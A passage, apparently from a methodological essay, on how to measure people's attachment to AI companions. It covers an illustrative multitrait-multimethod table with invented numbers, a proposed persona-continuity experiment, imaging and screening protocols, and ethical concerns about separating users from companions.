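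A choice with real stakes is a better test. Participants could give up some of a £20 bonus to spend the next week's sessions with their own companion instead of an equally capable new AI. Scores on an attachment questionnaire should predict how much they give up, even among people with the same scores for usefulness, habit and dependence. If they don't, the questionnaire adds nothing to those simpler measures.

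### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Scores on two questionnaires may correlate only because they were collected the same way. Some people choose high numbers whatever the question, and others want to seem consistent. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

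The numbers in this example are invented. Attachment and dependence are each measured by a questionnaire and by behaviour. The behavioural measure of attachment is the share of the bonus that people give up. The behavioural measure of dependence is how often they open any AI app during a weekend when they have agreed not to use one.

| Invented correlations | Attachment, questionnaire | Dependence, questionnaire | Attachment, behaviour | Dependence, behaviour |
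|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment, questionnaire | (.90) | | | |
| Dependence, questionnaire | .45 | (.88) | | |
| Attachment, behaviour | **.55** | .18 | (.75) | |
| Dependence, behaviour | .20 | **.50** | .25 | (.78) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. Those in bold show how well two methods agree about the same quality. Campbell and Fiske set four conditions:

1. The bold values should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Here they are .55 and .50.
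2. They should be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither quality nor method, which are .20 and .18.
3. They should be higher than the correlations between different qualities measured the same way, which are .45 for the questionnaires and .25 for behaviour.
4. The qualities should be related in the same pattern whichever methods are used. Two qualities have only one relationship, so there is no pattern to compare. A real study should add a third quality, such as usefulness.

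These invented measures meet the first three conditions. The table also shows an effect of method. Attachment and dependence correlate .45 when both are measured by questionnaire, but only about .2 when one is measured from behaviour.

If the two questionnaires correlated .80 with each other, and each correlated about .30 with both the behaviour it should predict and the behaviour the other should predict, they would be measuring nearly the same thing. Neither could then be called a measure of attachment as distinct from dependence. A researcher who had collected only questionnaires might present the .80 as evidence of validity. Li and colleagues used AI dependence in this way, as a related measure that their love scale should agree with. Some agreement is reasonable, but Campbell and Fiske held that a test can also fail because it correlates too highly with a test of something else.

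One of their real examples shows that a single method can mislead. In interviews, people's attitudes to their father and to their boss correlated .64, which suggests a general attitude to authority. But attitudes to the boss measured by interview correlated −.10 with those measured by checklist, so the two methods did not agree even about the boss.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, recommend that researchers estimate the correlations from several items per measure, so that they can correct for random error, and test the comparisons formally. In the invented table, the gap between .55 and .45 would not be statistically significant with 200 participants. It would take about 400.

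### Comparisons, samples and updates

Researchers who want to compare bonds with people, pets and AI need items that make sense for all three. "When I am frightened, I want to be with ___" works for a husband, a dog or a chatbot, but an item about asking for advice doesn't work for a dog. They can put items specific to AI, such as those about updates or lost memory, in a separate section and leave it out of the comparison.

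Marsh and colleagues point out that the second dimension of the matrix can be something other than a method. In their example it is the school subject, with motivation and achievement measured in each of five sciences. It could also be the target, with attachment and dependence measured for a partner, a pet and an AI. Few people have all three, so each participant could rate two. The loadings and intercepts should match across targets, and across companion apps, general assistants and voice assistants. If they don't, researchers should not compare the averages.

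Attached users are hard to find. Banks first recruited 400 people through a research panel, but most of them used general-purpose chatbots. A second round recruited 100 Replika and Character.AI users, and posts in online forums then brought in only 20 more people. Forums also attract unusually devoted users. A study should therefore recruit both involved and casual users and report their results separately.

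A study testing an attachment questionnaire needs a way to identify attached users that doesn't depend on their scores. An interviewer who has not seen the scores could ask users what happened the last time the AI was unavailable or changed, and judge from the answers who is attached. Those users should then score higher than people who use AI for just as many hours at work. If they don't, the questionnaire is probably measuring use rather than attachment.

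Finally, researchers should repeat the measurement after software updates. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) distinguishes what changed from why it changed, and researchers should record both. They should also ask whether the companion still seems to be the same one, separately from how attached the person feels. Questions for this already exist in research on people whose spouses have dementia. Ru describes a study in which a sense that the relationship had been broken was linked to difficulty communicating and to challenging behaviour, but not significantly to overall cognitive decline. The kind of change may therefore matter more than the amount, and the same could be true of software.

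Researchers can usefully compare grief scores after a change in the companion's personality with scores after an update to the app's payment page. If scores rise as much after the payment update, the items are measuring annoyance. They also need repeated scores from periods without updates, to know how much answers normally vary from month to month.

### Strength, flexibility and harm

A strong bond with an AI is not in itself a problem. Lakhan proposes separately measuring the strength of the attachment, how flexibly the person can adjust their use of the AI, and any later distress or damage to daily life. His two hypothetical users could have the same attachment score. One feels close to a companion and grieves when it changes, but sleeps and works as before. The other keeps talking despite having more important things to do, and loses sleep or becomes very distressed when trying to pause.

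Lakhan calls the second pattern "AI attachment dysregulation" when the difficulty is repeated and the distress or impairment is lasting and clinically significant. He proposes the term for research, not as a diagnosis, and sets no cut-off score. He also warns against circular evidence. If researchers define the problem partly by lost sleep, they can't use the same sleep questions to show that it causes lost sleep.

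Repeated choices are the best measure of flexibility. Ines might set herself the goal of being in bed by midnight on weekdays, and the researcher could record how often she stops talking to Rowan in time. Some months later, the researcher would use separate measures of her sleep and missed work. Lakhan's main test is whether inflexibility towards a particular AI predicts later difficulties after accounting for earlier symptoms, strength of attachment, general dependence on AI, problematic digital use and access to other support. He accepts that the idea would have little value if existing measures of dependence predicted those difficulties equally well.

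Researchers also have to consider what alternatives the person has, because someone who can't easily leave the house may have good reason to keep talking to an AI.

### An experiment on continuity

Lakhan suggests comparing a familiar persona with an unfamiliar assistant while changing how continuous the persona seems. Both should be equally capable, reply equally fast and have the same information about the user. Khan and Blagrove propose a related test for robots, in which researchers keep, erase or transfer a robot's history with its user. They expect someone with a selective bond to prefer the original even when another robot has received the whole history.

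A software companion and its copy can behave identically, so they would differ only in what people know about them. Ru expects this knowledge to affect whether users think a companion is still the same one, though nobody has tested this for AI. An experiment could use this difference in knowledge without deceiving anyone.

Participants would first spend six months with a persona that the researchers host on one unchanging model. After an announced one-day pause, the researchers would randomly divide the participants into four groups for a week.

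| Group | What participants meet | What the researchers truthfully tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Resumed | Their persona, with its history | The original conversation is continuing |
| Copied | Their persona, with its history | This is a new copy, and the original is on hold |
| Replaced | A new persona with the same facts about them | This is a new assistant |
| Slowed | Their persona, with its history | The original conversation is continuing, but replies will be slow |

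Participants would rate mourning and disappointment separately, and the researchers would record whom each participant turned to on bad days. Everyone would then get the original AI back.

If people care only about usefulness, only the slowed group should mind. If they are attached to a character, the replaced group should mourn, but the copied group should not. Mourning in the copied group would be the strongest evidence of a bond with one irreplaceable individual, as in Ainsworth's definition. People who are content with the copy may still be attached to something, as the owner of the plush aubergine was.

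Researchers would have to check that the personas are equally capable. Kirk and colleagues ran 12 standard tests on their model. Across the range used in the trials, most scores stayed within 2% to 5% of the original's, but the warmer versions were more sycophantic. People also rated the warmer versions' memory 13 points higher out of 100, even when neither version had a memory. Researchers should therefore ask participants how useful and how personal each AI seemed.

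People who are already devoted to a companion may also rate any new chatbot highly, as *How AI Companionship Develops* found. Random assignment should spread them evenly across the groups. With about 175 people in each of four groups (700 in total), the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups. Six months may be too short for a full attachment to form, so a null result would not rule out attachment in people who have had a companion for years.

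### A protocol for brain imaging

Lakhan treats brain measures as optional and exploratory, and says that no neural signature is established. A team that wants to use a scanner could proceed as follows:

1. Establish outside the scanner, by questionnaire and behaviour, which participants appear to be attached and to what.
2. Let each participant choose the forms that best represent the companion, such as its name, voice, portrait or messages. Draw the particular examples at random.
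3. Match each example with one from another AI that the participant likes and knows well but would not mind losing. Add a friend and a useful app as further comparisons.
4. Use at least two forms for each person, such as written messages and a voice. A response to the companion should appear with both.
5. Scan everyone twice, a few weeks apart, to find out how stable the differences between people are.
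6. Register the brain regions, comparisons, sample size and reasons for excluding people before the first scan.

The researchers should predict that people whose brains respond more to their own companion than to the other AI will also give up more of their bonus to keep it. If the two are unrelated, the brain response may reflect familiarity or pleasure. Even if they are related, the researchers should not call anyone attached on the basis of a scan alone.

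Heart rate and skin conductance are cheaper to record and have a similar limitation. Khan and Blagrove regard bodily regulation as hard evidence because a copyable persona cannot by itself make a user's body depend on one specific agent. But the user's beliefs might create that dependence. If Ines thinks a copy is the original Rowan, her pulse may slow just as much.

### Costs and objections

Chat logs are the best record of when people seek comfort, but they may also contain sexual conversations, medical details and secrets about people who never agreed to take part. Asking participants to paste in their conversations, as Banks did, excludes people who refuse, and those people may be the most attached. Lakhan recommends collecting as little intimate content as possible. A program on the participant's own phone could count the conversations that follow a bad day and send the researcher only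 the totals. The researcher couldn't check those totals for mistakes, so a few volunteers should read their own chats and compare what they find with the program's counts.

Separation raises a harder ethical problem, because the most informative test of a bond could also cause the most distress. Researchers should not take away a companion that someone already has, but they can study milder or natural separations. Khan and Blagrove suggest a method from research on infants, in which the partner stays present but stops responding for less than a minute. As they acknowledge, an AI that stops responding also looks broken, so the study needs a comparison with an ordinary fault.

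App closures offer more realistic evidence. Scientific American reports that when the companion app Soulmate was about to shut down, Banks got her university's ethics approval within about 24 hours and studied the users' reactions. Other teams could get a study approved in advance and wait for the next closure, but they would still have no scores from before the announcement unless they were already following some users.

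Researchers who create a persona for a study also have to end it. Participants can't fully consent at the start to losing a persona they haven't met yet, so researchers should ask for consent again before any pause and let participants keep their persona's file. *"Death" of a Chatbot* found that no major companion platform had deliberately designed an ending, so researchers have little established practice to copy. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm and end the session, weekly debriefings, and advice at the end about relationships with AI.

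The full set of measures would ask a lot of participants. Kirk's trial suggests that paid volunteers will tolerate a demanding schedule, since 91% of those who had at least one session took part in the final one four weeks later. Repeated questions could also change the bond. A participant who is asked every evening whether she would miss her chatbot may begin to worry about losing it. A comparison group that answers only at the beginning and end would show whether this happens.

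Commercial models can change halfway through a study. Researchers can avoid this by running an open-weight model, which they can download and keep unchanged, as Kirk's team did. But that team's model was much smaller than the leading models of the time, and a bond with a research chatbot may not resemble one with a product that someone chose. It makes sense to use a fixed model for experiments and to follow users of commercial products separately, recording every change to the models.

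A rough questionnaire can be good enough for researchers and clinicians who only want to find people who need help, if it predicts later difficulties and a positive result leads only to a conversation. It does not have to measure attachment, but they need to know how often it is wrong. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 AI users are in serious difficulty, and that a questionnaire identifies 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. It would flag 24 people who need help and 97 who don't. That may be acceptable to a counsellor offering a chat, but not to a regulator or company deciding whose access to restrict. The questionnaire should also be named after the difficulties it predicts, so that nobody mistakes its scores for evidence about bonds.

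### A minimum version for a small team

A team with a few thousand pounds and no laboratory could do the following in about three months:

- Interview 15 to 20 users about a draft of 12 items, three for each marker, and drop or rewrite those that people agree with for the wrong reasons.
- Recruit 200 people, half of them emotionally involved with a named AI and half using one heavily for work. Insert the AI's name into every item, and record the app, model, memory setting and date.
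- Add three items each on usefulness, habit, dependence and caregiving, and two on whether AI seems conscious and is conscious.
- Offer everyone the choice between their own AI and an equally capable new one, with part of a small bonus at stake. Count how often they use any AI on a weekend when they have agreed not to.
- Repeat the questionnaire a month later, and again after the next major update if there is one.

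With 200 people, the team could tell a correlation of .55 from one of .20, enough to show whether the attachment items predict attachment behaviour better than they predict dependence. The team could not reliably detect smaller differences or test invariance across targets, so it should not report that people are as attached to chatbots as to their partners. It should state whether each marker was met, not met or not tested. It would have to record the secure base as not tested, since this version doesn't include observing whether people explore with more confidence.
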